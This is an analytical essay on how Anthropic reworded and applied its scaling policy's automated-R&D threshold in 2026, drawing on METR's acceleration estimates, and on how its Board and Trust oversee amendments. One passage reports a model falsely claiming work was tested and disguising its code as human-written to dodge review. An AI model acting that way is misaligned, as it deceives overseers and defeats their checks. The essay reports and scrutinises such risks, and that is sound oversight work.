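Under version 3.1, a deeper slump could have led Anthropic to announce a "dramatic acceleration" in a year when AI improved more slowly than before. If the scaleup without AI would have been only 2×, an actual figure of 5× would be more than double the expected rate, even though progress had slowed from 9×.

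Anthropic explained in the changelog that the question had come up in discussion and that it wouldn't consider the threshold crossed in such a case. It argued that if other factors keep offsetting the help from AI, there could be a strong argument for expecting progress to continue at the same pace. Anthropic meant the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster, but admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

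The arithmetic partly supports this argument. If chips and ideas became plentiful again and AI still tripled the gain from algorithms, the scaleup would be 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, which is one and a half times the normal rate. Even after the slump ended, AI would have to contribute another factor of three to reach 81.

Version 3.4 also partly restored version 3.0's comparison of progress with a fixed historical period. Version 3.1 had replaced that period with a moving estimate, which made a slow year count. Version 3.4 is weaker than the text it replaced, but it is much less clear that it is weaker than the text from February.

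The safeguards that Anthropic attaches to the threshold make the argument less convincing. They include logging all critical AI development and checking the logs for concerning behaviour by AI systems. Such checks become more important as AI does more of the research, whether or not overall progress speeds up. In an extreme case, human researchers might achieve nothing on their own while AI kept progress at its old pace. The staff test would be met if the models could replace everyone at competitive cost. If they did 95% of the work but still needed people for the rest, neither test would be met.

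Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work, which might cover some of these dangers. But its plan for that threshold is mainly to describe the situation in its Risk Reports.

### How close Anthropic was in July

Version 3.4 took effect four weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and shortly before it released Claude Opus 5. Neither model seems to have been near the automated R&D threshold, even under the earlier wording.

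Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 remained well below the level of the company's engineers and that the model's abilities were on the expected trendline. Its examples of the model's failings included reporting a software release as healthy without checking it properly, saying it had tested work when it hadn't, and trying to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic then judged that Opus 5 was about as capable at AI research as Mythos 5 and "not close to substituting" for its research staff.

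The August Risk Report has more direct evidence on speed. According to a Benzinga article on Webull, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but didn't yet believe it had doubled the pace. Version 3.1 makes nearly the same comparison, but for progress rather than pace. Doubling the pace of research wouldn't necessarily double progress, so Anthropic had probably not reached the version 3.1 threshold either, and probably didn't need the July amendment to avoid it.

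Anthropic became less sure of its estimate because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned the February Risk Report, found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about this risk. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, so it had better information than most critics have.

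Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, had no plan to release it, and saw signs of acceleration in automated research. Withholding a model from customers does little to reduce the risk from that acceleration, because Anthropic can still use the model to build the next one.

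Anthropic nevertheless concluded in the August report that its models didn't meet the reworded threshold, and it rated the overall risk from automated R&D as low, according to the article on Webull.

### What crossing a threshold still changed

If Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 crossed CB-2, its plan would have called for ASL-3-strength protections over a wider range of uses, and for advice to policymakers on detecting new threats early. Anthropic was already providing much of that wider protection. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, partly because state weapons programmes might use a powerful model to speed up their work.

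The new wording therefore saved Anthropic little effort in June, but it left the company freer to relax its safeguards later. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has loosened the biology safeguards on a public model this year. There are good reasons to loosen a filter that blocks almost all biology, since it also hinders ordinary researchers. But because CB-2 had officially not been crossed, Anthropic could do this without having to keep the wider protections the threshold requires.

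Crossing CB-2 would also have been embarrassing. Anthropic's Risk Reports must discuss whether it has crossed each threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard it recommends for the industry. For CB-2, that standard is probably security around SL4, and Karnofsky had seen no plausible way to keep out state-backed attackers in time. Anthropic would probably have had to report that it was running a model past the threshold without the security it recommended. GovAI also notes that the Board and the Trust would have had to approve the report if it called the industry-wide risk high and relied heavily on the danger from rival models to justify going ahead.

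Most of the safeguards listed for automated R&D apply before the threshold is reached. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere. On the day version 3.1 took effect, it announced that it had already launched the ambitious security research projects on the list. It also added classifiers to Fable 5 that detect attempts to use the model for frontier AI development and route those requests to an Opus model. These classifiers restrict customers, but the threshold concerns Anthropic's own research.

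The definition matters mainly because a model that meets it counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must then get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and leaves out important information. Anthropic doesn't have this duty for models without the label, although since version 3.2 the Trust has been able to request a review anyway.

The promises to delay that depend on competitors also apply only to models with this label, so changing the definition could still remove a pause. Suppose Anthropic is clearly ahead, no rival will soon have a comparable model, and AI raises the year's progress from threefold to ninefold, as in the table. If Anthropic judges that the model crosses the version 3.1 threshold, it has to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Under version 3.4, the model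 isn't highly capable and the promise doesn't apply. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the choice to the company.

With an earlier threshold, less would depend on one definition. In versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4, Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add thresholds that come sooner or are easier to measure, with lighter safeguards. Anthropic dropped its earlier threshold, AI R&D-4, in February.

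## The threshold reported as met in November 2026, and the delay that followed

Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated R&D threshold four months after rewording that threshold for the second time. Twenty days later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model. By then the RSP called for a delay at this threshold only in a few situations, and Amodei described the steps he announced as voluntary. The order of events still resembles what the original policy promised, which was that Anthropic would slow down after reaching a threshold.

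### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Zinner, whose newsletter credits a bot as co-author, links to all three filings and quotes the paragraph that changed.

In the October version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened once, and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had determined that the threshold was met. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

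Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article checked by an editor, gives a similar account at second hand. It cites CASRAI, a research administration organisation, for the change from "may imminently meet" to "has met" by 10 November. Its claim that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP relies only on the headline and opening of a *Financial Times* article. Zinner's quotations are better evidence, and they support the narrower claim that Anthropic had decided it met one threshold and was still "evaluating the implications".

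Anthropic's most recent release at that point was Claude Mythos 5.2, and its system card carries the date 9 November, one day earlier than the final amendment. In the card, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. This doesn't contradict the prospectus, because the card covers one existing model, while in the prospectus Anthropic relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. According to Zinner, Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

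Anthropic's prospectus was an odd place to first disclose that the threshold had been met. On 5 November, co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress inside Anthropic, including where it stood against the RSP. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full. On 10 November, Anthropic gave its RSP status in the prospectus's list of risks for investors, without the promised analysis. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

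Anthropic had not reworded the threshold a third time before declaring it met, since its policy page listed no version of the policy after 3.4. The latest dated entry on the page was the August Risk Report. The steps Amodei announced on 30 November don't seem to have produced a new version either, because he wrote that the company hoped to formalise them over time.

### What METR measured

Five days before the final amendment, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had far better access than outside reviewers usually get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores,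 training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before then.

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
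| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making almost two years of progress in one. Bot Mutiny offers two possible reasons the figure for all developers is lower. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

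The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it added unreleased models. Someone who looked only at public releases could reasonably have missed much of the change.

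METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers were still using the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

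The estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress on those may be faster than on the rest of a researcher's job. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and it wasn't confident in that conclusion.

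Anthropic's employees gave a much larger estimate in informal Slack polls, where users of the best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average. METR gave these answers very little weight, because respondents had put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to the February Risk Report, criticising it for relying on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

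The biggest weakness is that outsiders can't check the work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed them up. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's conclusions harder to check but thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to reproduce it. That is a sensible worry if the causes are easy to copy. But removing the evidence leaves readers relying on METR's judgment about material that, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations.

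### Why "twice as fast" doesn't settle the question

METR compared Anthropic's progress with its earlier rate. Its headline resembles the threshold, but the threshold also requires progress to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.

Suppose Anthropic used to make one year's progress per year and now makes two. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra year, Anthropic would have made 1.2 years' progress without it. Double that is 2.4, so a pace of two falls short. If AI's share stays at 80%, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 to be double Anthropic's pace without AI. That is within METR's range but near the top.

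This calculation is only a rough check, because it assumes AI contributed nothing to the old pace and applies METR's 80% in the simplest way. People who had seen more of the evidence also disagreed. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought from reading the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Because Anthropic relied on what it expected, it could declare the threshold met without first settling whether it had already been crossed.

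A good reason to allow this is that benchmark scores measure existing models, so a company that waits for the trend to show up in them will apply its safeguards late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and METR says the redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models.

### How close Anthropic was in the summer

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

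In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate there was an acceleration by a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

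The public sentence was accurate about the central estimate, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader would hardly have guessed how small the gap was, or that Anthropic considered it plausible that there was no gap. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

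The July amendment, version 3.4, made the threshold harder to reach. It took effect on 8 July, a week before the date METR assessed. Judging by the public figures, Anthropic seemed to have had little need for the change. But if its models may have met the harder wording by 15 July, they are at least as likely to have met the easier wording of version 3.1. The amendment may therefore have postponed a declaration that Anthropic would otherwise have had to consider that summer. Its public explanation, about years in which everything except AI slows down, may still have been sincere, but it did not describe Anthropic's situation, because the company's progress was speeding up at the time.

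### What the crossing required Anthropic to do

The measures in the policy's plan for automated R&D, such as logging AI development and testing the models' alignment, don't stop training or deployment. Anthropic had committed to most of them before November and had completed one, the goal for finding jailbreaks, in October. Declaring the threshold met made this work more urgent but added few new measures.

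Anthropic doesn't promise to follow its stricter industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. But it must discuss them in its Risk Reports, so a future report should show how far the company's security falls short of them.

It is uncertain whether the outside review and delay duties for "highly capable" models applied in November. A model is highly capable if it reaches the automated R&D threshold, but Anthropic declared the threshold met based on its expectations and did not name a model. If no current model qualifies, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having a model that these duties cover.

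The duty to delay probably wouldn't have applied anyway. One of the two conditions requires a clear lead, which Anthropic could hardly claim, since Amodei wrote in his essay that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". The other condition isn't met if even one rival is careless.

Version 2.2 would have been far more demanding. If a model had reached the equivalent threshold, AI R&D-5, Anthropic would have had to pause until adequate safeguards were ready, unless it used the exception for unsafe rivals. Karnofsky thought that could take years.

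### What Amodei announced on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable" but that companies should slow down enough to handle a dangerous period safely. He also proposed legislation and announced three limits on Anthropic's own work.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would use the time mainly to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. The security work included setting up new computing systems that make the weights harder to steal, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical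 staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. It had kept releasing updates to Mythos and Fable in the preceding months, and Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models, both internally and to customers, had caused "costly delays". A pause in general release keeps a model from most customers but does not by itself stop Anthropic's researchers from using it, and the automated R&D threshold concerns that internal use.

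The third limit directly restricts internal use. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as experimental, and Amodei called it a small first step towards a speed limit. Nolan reports that Amodei thinks perhaps 60 to 90 days might be right for the industry.

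During a two-week wait, Anthropic's researchers could continue using the previous model, so they would lose only the extra help that the new one would have given them. Anthropic finished Models 2, 3 and 4 within about four months. At that pace, a 14-day wait after each model would take up a noticeable part of the time before the next, and a wait of 60 to 90 days could last until the next model was ready.

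Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the training delay, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Nolan reports rumours from the previous weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them, and some experts dismissed some of the claims as overblown or mistaken. The rumours are too weakly supported to count against Amodei's explanation.

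### Did Anthropic hold itself to the threshold?

A defender of Anthropic could argue that its actions in November disprove the charge of evasion. The company was close to a threshold it had written itself, and it declared the threshold met nine days before its shares began trading, using the broadest part of the definition, which covers expected progress. It could have cited the uncertainty about Mythos 5.2 and waited for more data, or reworded the definition again. After the declaration, it gave up at least six weeks in a race where, by Amodei's account, companies are only months apart.

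The delay also went further than Anthropic had led investors to expect, because the company slowed down alone in November. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators (outside testers with employee-like access) on its own, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

A sceptic would say that the declaration did Anthropic little harm. It triggered no halt, and most of the measures in the plan were already under way. It might even have appealed to some investors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as depending on "closing the loop", or using its models to build better ones, and says it told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it did this. For such a company, doubling the rate of progress is partly good news. Anthropic also presented faster progress as a danger, and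 Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* reports its warning that AI-assisted research could move faster than its safety measures. But companies have legal reasons to disclose material risks before selling shares, so the wording of a prospectus is weaker evidence of candour than a voluntary announcement would have been.

The sceptic is right about the declaration. Karnofsky predicted in February that Anthropic would report more honestly once an unwelcome finding no longer forced a pause, and the November declaration fits his prediction well. But because the declaration didn't require a pause, we can't tell whether Anthropic would have made it if it had. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside the company suggests that it would have been much harder.

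The delay is better evidence in Anthropic's favour, because the company gave up six weeks of training and the work of more than 100 engineers, and no rule seems to have required it to. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to the Associated Press story carried by WPXI, but one day's share price can have many causes, and the rise doesn't restore the lost training or work.

There is no direct evidence connecting the delay to the threshold. The Associated Press, CNN, Axios and *Fortune* reports on the essay don't mention the determination of 10 November. McCandlish had promised "new steps" on safety in the same report that would set out where Anthropic stood against its policy, which suggests that the company was working on both together. But Anthropic also had other reasons to act. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several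 prominent safety researchers had broken with it. Amodei had been calling for a slower industry since September.

Anthropic also chose the terms of its delay. Under version 2.2, a required pause in training would have lasted until the company met a written security standard. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the new delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, but news reports on his essay mention no standard that the safeguards must meet before training begins.

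## What approval by the Board and the Trust can prevent

The Board has to consult the Trust before it amends the RSP, but the Trust has no vote. The Trust elects most of the directors, so its influence depends on whom it has chosen and whether it would replace them over a disagreement.

### Who decides and who advises

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the Board and the Trust have more power over some decisions than over others.

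| Decision | CEO and RSO | Board | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amending the policy | Propose | Must approve | Gives advice |
| Approving an ordinary Risk Report | Decide | Learns of the decision afterwards | Learns of the decision afterwards |
| Approving a Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too | Must approve | Must approve | Must approve |
| Choosing outside reviewers | Company selects them | Gives advice | Must approve |
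| Ordering an extra outside review | No special role | No special role | Can require one |

Voting on an amendment is the Board's main chance to control the thresholds. The CEO and the RSO decide whether a model has crossed one, and since version 2.0 the Board hasn't approved the tests in advance. If directors accept a loosely worded threshold, they normally don't vote again when the two officers apply it to a model.

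Anthropic described the Trust's work as selecting directors and "advising the Board and leadership" when it announced a new trustee. The policy doesn't give the Trust a minimum time to consider a proposed amendment or require the Board to answer the Trust's objections, so the directors could approve a change on the same day they heard a strong objection to it.

### How many directors the Trust elects

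The Trust's share of the Board has grown. It was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). By the time Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, it had the right to elect four of seven, according to *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026).

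The Trust has the right to four board seats, but on 7 October the LessWrong user loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found only three of them filled: by Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected. The CEO could break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

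The empty seat could have changed the result of a close vote. The RSP doesn't specify what majority an amendment needs, but if a simple majority is enough, four Trust-elected directors on a full Board could defeat an amendment by four votes to three. In October, the same disagreement would have produced a three-three tie, which Amodei could have broken in favour of a change he had proposed himself.

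The seat was also empty in July, when the Board approved version 3.4, which made the threshold for automated R&D harder to reach. If the same tie-break rule applied then, the Trust's directors could not have stopped that amendment without help from one of the other directors, though there is no sign that they wanted to stop it.

The CEO has an advantage even with a full Board. If the three directors whom the Trust doesn't elect support his proposal, he needs one more vote, so the four Trust-elected directors can block it only if none of them votes for it. They have no general duty to vote as the trustees would like. Like the rest of the Board, they must form their own view of what is good for the company and its mission, and they may agree with management.

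### What the share listing changed

The Trust's role in amendments comes from the RSP, so the listing didn't change it. Under the structure described in Anthropic's October prospectus, the Trust also kept its power to elect and remove most of the directors.

Before the listing, preferred shareholders elected one of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Anthropic's seven co-founders now control the election of all of those directors through a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Because the CEO is one of the founders, a director they elect is less likely to side with the Trust against him.

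It is less clear who can overrule the Trust. An older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it under terms Anthropic had not fully disclosed. In October, loops found nothing in the company's charter letting other shareholders do this without the Trust's consent, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus later that month and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

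If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule the Trust run or work for the company it oversees. That would matter in a fight over control of the Board, but much less for an ordinary amendment, because the Board can already approve one against the Trust's advice.

### How the Trust could fight an amendment

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust can't dismiss the CEO directly. The Trust therefore has to work through the directors. When the Board consulted it about a proposed amendment, the Trust could warn the directors it had elected that it would replace them if they approved the change. A credible warning might be enough to stop the amendment, and it wouldn't need to be public.

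Replacing directors after the vote would work less well. Anthropic can apply an amended policy the day it publishes it, so it could train or release a model while the Trust was still looking for candidates. By October, the Trust had left the Kreps seat open for about five months, so it may not fill seats quickly.

The new directors would also have trouble restoring the old wording. Under the policy, the CEO and the RSO propose amendments, and both would have wanted the weaker text. A determined Board could order them to restore the old wording, or replace the CEO, but by then the dispute would be about who runs Anthropic. Trustees might go that far if they thought the company was abandoning its mission, but they are very unlikely to do so over the definition of an insider or the baseline for measuring AI progress.

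### What version 3.2 gave the Trust

In version 3.2 (29 April 2026), Anthropic committed to briefing the Trust regularly, let it approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, and gave it the right to order a review of all or part of a Risk Report. Each of these changes could help the Trust understand what an amendment does, though none gives it a veto over amendments.

The briefings are probably the most useful. They cover model training, tests of the models' abilities, safeguards and risk analyses, so a well-briefed trustee could ask whether a proposed wording would let a particular model pass. The Trust had a chance to ask this 27 days later, when Anthropic reworded the threshold for novel weapons. Two weeks after that, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which probably would have met the old threshold. Anthropic has not disclosed what the trustees knew about the model or what advice they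 gave.

Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to choose a reviewer, so the Trust can reject one who is too friendly to the company or underqualified. Version 3.4 already bars reviewing organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic and individual reviewers with close personal relationships there, but someone still has to judge whether a candidate would be candid. Anthropic only has to consult the Board about this choice. It needs the Board's approval for amendments and only has to consult the Trust, though it could have given the Trust a right of approval there too.

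Outside reviewers assess the reasoning in Anthropic's Risk Reports and recommend ways to reduce risk, so they can criticise the effects of a weaker threshold and recommend that Anthropic restore an earlier definition. But Anthropic writes these reports under the amended policy, and it asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving one. METR's review of the August report came out in November, four months after the July amendment. The Trust can also ask for a private review, which might inform the trustees without putting public pressure on the company.

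### An approval right that the Board can remove

The Trust's strongest right under the RSP concerns arguments about what Anthropic calls marginal risk, in which a company claims that its own model adds little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Such an argument can be correct, but every company in a race can make it at the same time. Anthropic therefore requires both the Board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report if the argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead.

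Suppose Anthropic reports that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and argues that it should release a new model because two rivals have released similar ones. If the Board approves the report but the Trust refuses, then under the current text Anthropic can't release the model based on that report.

The CEO and the RSO then propose an amendment, which needs only the Board's approval. The Board consults the Trust, which objects, but the Board adopts the amendment anyway on 8 March. Anthropic publishes the new version that day and goes ahead. The Trust could veto the report but could only advise on the amendment that abolished its veto, and Anthropic followed its policy throughout.

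This would be hard to do quietly, because Anthropic would have to record the change in the changelog, where readers would see that it had taken a right away from the Trust. The directors would also be defying the body that elects most of them. I expect Anthropic would avoid such an open confrontation, especially as a listed company.

Anthropic could get around the rule more easily by interpreting it narrowly. GovAI says joint approval is necessary when a decision is "partly based" on marginal risk, but version 3.4 requires it only when marginal risk plays a major role. If the argument plays a minor role, the report must include extra analysis, but the Trust doesn't have to approve the decision. The policy doesn't explain how to tell a major role from a minor one, and the CEO and the RSO normally make judgments of this kind.

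The joint-approval rule mentions only Risk Reports. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model before the next Risk Report is due, it has to publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. Read literally, the rule would let Anthropic use a marginal-risk argument in that analysis without asking the Trust, though doing so would defeat the rule's purpose.

### What the internal checks can catch

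Anthropic also has checks on whether it follows the RSP, but they work much better against a broken rule than against a rewritten one.

| Check | Breach of the current text | Amendment that skipped a required step | Weakening change adopted properly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff reports of noncompliance | Can catch it | Can catch it, if staff know about the missing step | Can't treat it as a breach |
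| Quarterly updates to the Board | Pass on any reports | Pass on any reports | Nothing to pass on |
| Roughly yearly outside review | Can catch it, if it concerns a main procedure | Can catch it | Would find that Anthropic complied |

Staff can choose who receives a report. The options include the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's own conduct, a Board member must be among the recipients. This matters for amendments because the RSO helps propose them. If the RSO told the Board that the Trust had been consulted when it hadn't, an employee could report this without going through the RSO.

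In March 2026, Anthropic announced that it had expanded these channels and added a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation. An employee who asks could learn that a safeguard they thought was compulsory no longer is, so there is no violation to report.

The Board's quarterly updates cover every report, whether or not the company substantiated it. They could expose an evasive amendment if several employees had reported that Anthropic was failing to meet a security requirement and the CEO and the RSO then proposed to narrow that requirement. The directors would have good reason to connect the proposal to the reports. But Anthropic could adopt the amendment before the next quarterly update arrived, since it issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 within eight weeks.

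The yearly review covers only procedure, so it could detect an amendment the Board adopted without consulting the Trust, but not a threshold that is too high.

Employees can also object openly to an amendment that breaks no rule. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, and such objections may be the only internal check on an amendment that weakens the policy but was properly adopted. This check works only if staff know enough to see the problem. Before July, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff. Version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 people and to give other regular-clearance staff a minimally redacted copy. Anthropic made the change because it considers some information too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. That is sensible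 for security, but fewer employees may be able to judge how a reworded threshold affects a particular model.

### Has either body ever refused?

Anthropic has published no record of the Board or the Trust refusing, delaying or altering an amendment. The policy's changelog covers all eight revisions up to July 2026 and lists no objection from either body.

The changelog isn't strong evidence that the Board and the Trust approve everything, because it lists only changes that the Board adopted. It wouldn't show a proposal that the Board had rejected, or a draft that the CEO and the RSO had softened after a difficult meeting. Anthropic sometimes describes where a change came from. It credits readers with prompting version 3.1, and attributes the R&D threshold in version 3.4 to "discussion", without saying who took part.

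Of the amendments, version 3.2 is the most likely to reflect the Trust's influence. In it, Anthropic gave the Trust new powers over outside review, nine weeks after removing the duty to pause. The trustees may have asked for these powers in return for accepting the earlier rewrite, or Anthropic's staff may have thought of them independently. Anthropic's announcement didn't explain their origin. Publishing even a short summary of the Trust's advice on each amendment would make such questions much easier to answer.

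### Why approval may still deter

The approval rule probably stops some amendments before they reach a vote, because the CEO and the RSO have to present any change to people who don't work for them and may ask awkward questions.

Delay is the least convincing part of this argument. Versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 took effect 27 days apart, so approval evidently doesn't delay a small change for long. A few weeks could still matter if a training run was about to reach a limit, because the company would have to comply with the old text in the meantime.

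Records are a better deterrent. A Board vote on a change normally produces a written proposal and minutes, which could later show what the officers told the directors about the models then in training. Anthropic doesn't publish these documents, but an executive who expects investigators or a court to read them has a reason to be careful. An interpretation by the RSO needn't create a comparable record at Board level.

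Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom the company materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. They couldn't properly approve a weaker safeguard only because the stronger one was expensive. But this duty leaves them a lot of discretion. Anthropic defended the February rewrite by arguing that pausing while other developers continued could make the world less safe, and a director who believed that could vote in good conscience to remove the pause.

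The directors and trustees might not recognise a harmful amendment. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise, along with national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The Standard reports that the Board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. Both have careers outside Anthropic and reputations to protect, which should make them more willing to refuse an indefensible amendment. But Narasimhan heads a drug company and Liddell is a former White House official, so neither is an obvious person to spot a problem in how Anthropic measures AI progress.

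Board approval is therefore most likely to stop a crude change, such as dropping a safeguard the week before a model needs it, and much less likely to stop a technical one. In May 2025, the Board approved the footnote that narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard. To understand its effect, a director would have had to ask how many employees could request access to the systems that process model weights, and whether Anthropic could have certified that it met the standard as previously worded. The policy doesn't require the CEO and the RSO to include either answer in a proposal.

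## What publication duties and the law can prevent

The Board can weaken the RSP against the Trust's advice, but under the policy's own rules it can't do so in secret. California, New York and the European Union have since written similar publication rules into law for the largest AI developers. These laws make it risky for a company to hide a change to its safety framework or to ignore the framework while it is in force, but they do much less to stop the company from changing it.

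### What outsiders can see

Anthropic must publish an amended policy by its effective date, log the differences, and keep the current version on its website. It doesn't have to publish redlines or keep older versions online, although it has kept all the older versions on its policy page.

Readers can often learn more from a redline comparing the two texts than from the changelog. Anthropic said in its short note on version 3.3 that the threshold for novel weapons had changed, but not that a model now had to replace a specialist to reach it. Anthropic wrote a much longer entry for version 3.4, but still didn't mention that further acceleration now had to be likely rather than possible.

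Redlines also help readers check changes that a company calls minor, such as the May 2025 footnote or the "smaller edits for style and clarity" in version 3.1. They would help less with a rewrite like version 3.0, where nearly every line is new.

Anthropic makes some changes outside the policy, so they never appear in a redline. It has promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but the "specifics" may change, with updates in the Risk Reports. Readers may therefore wait months to learn that Anthropic has replaced a safeguard.

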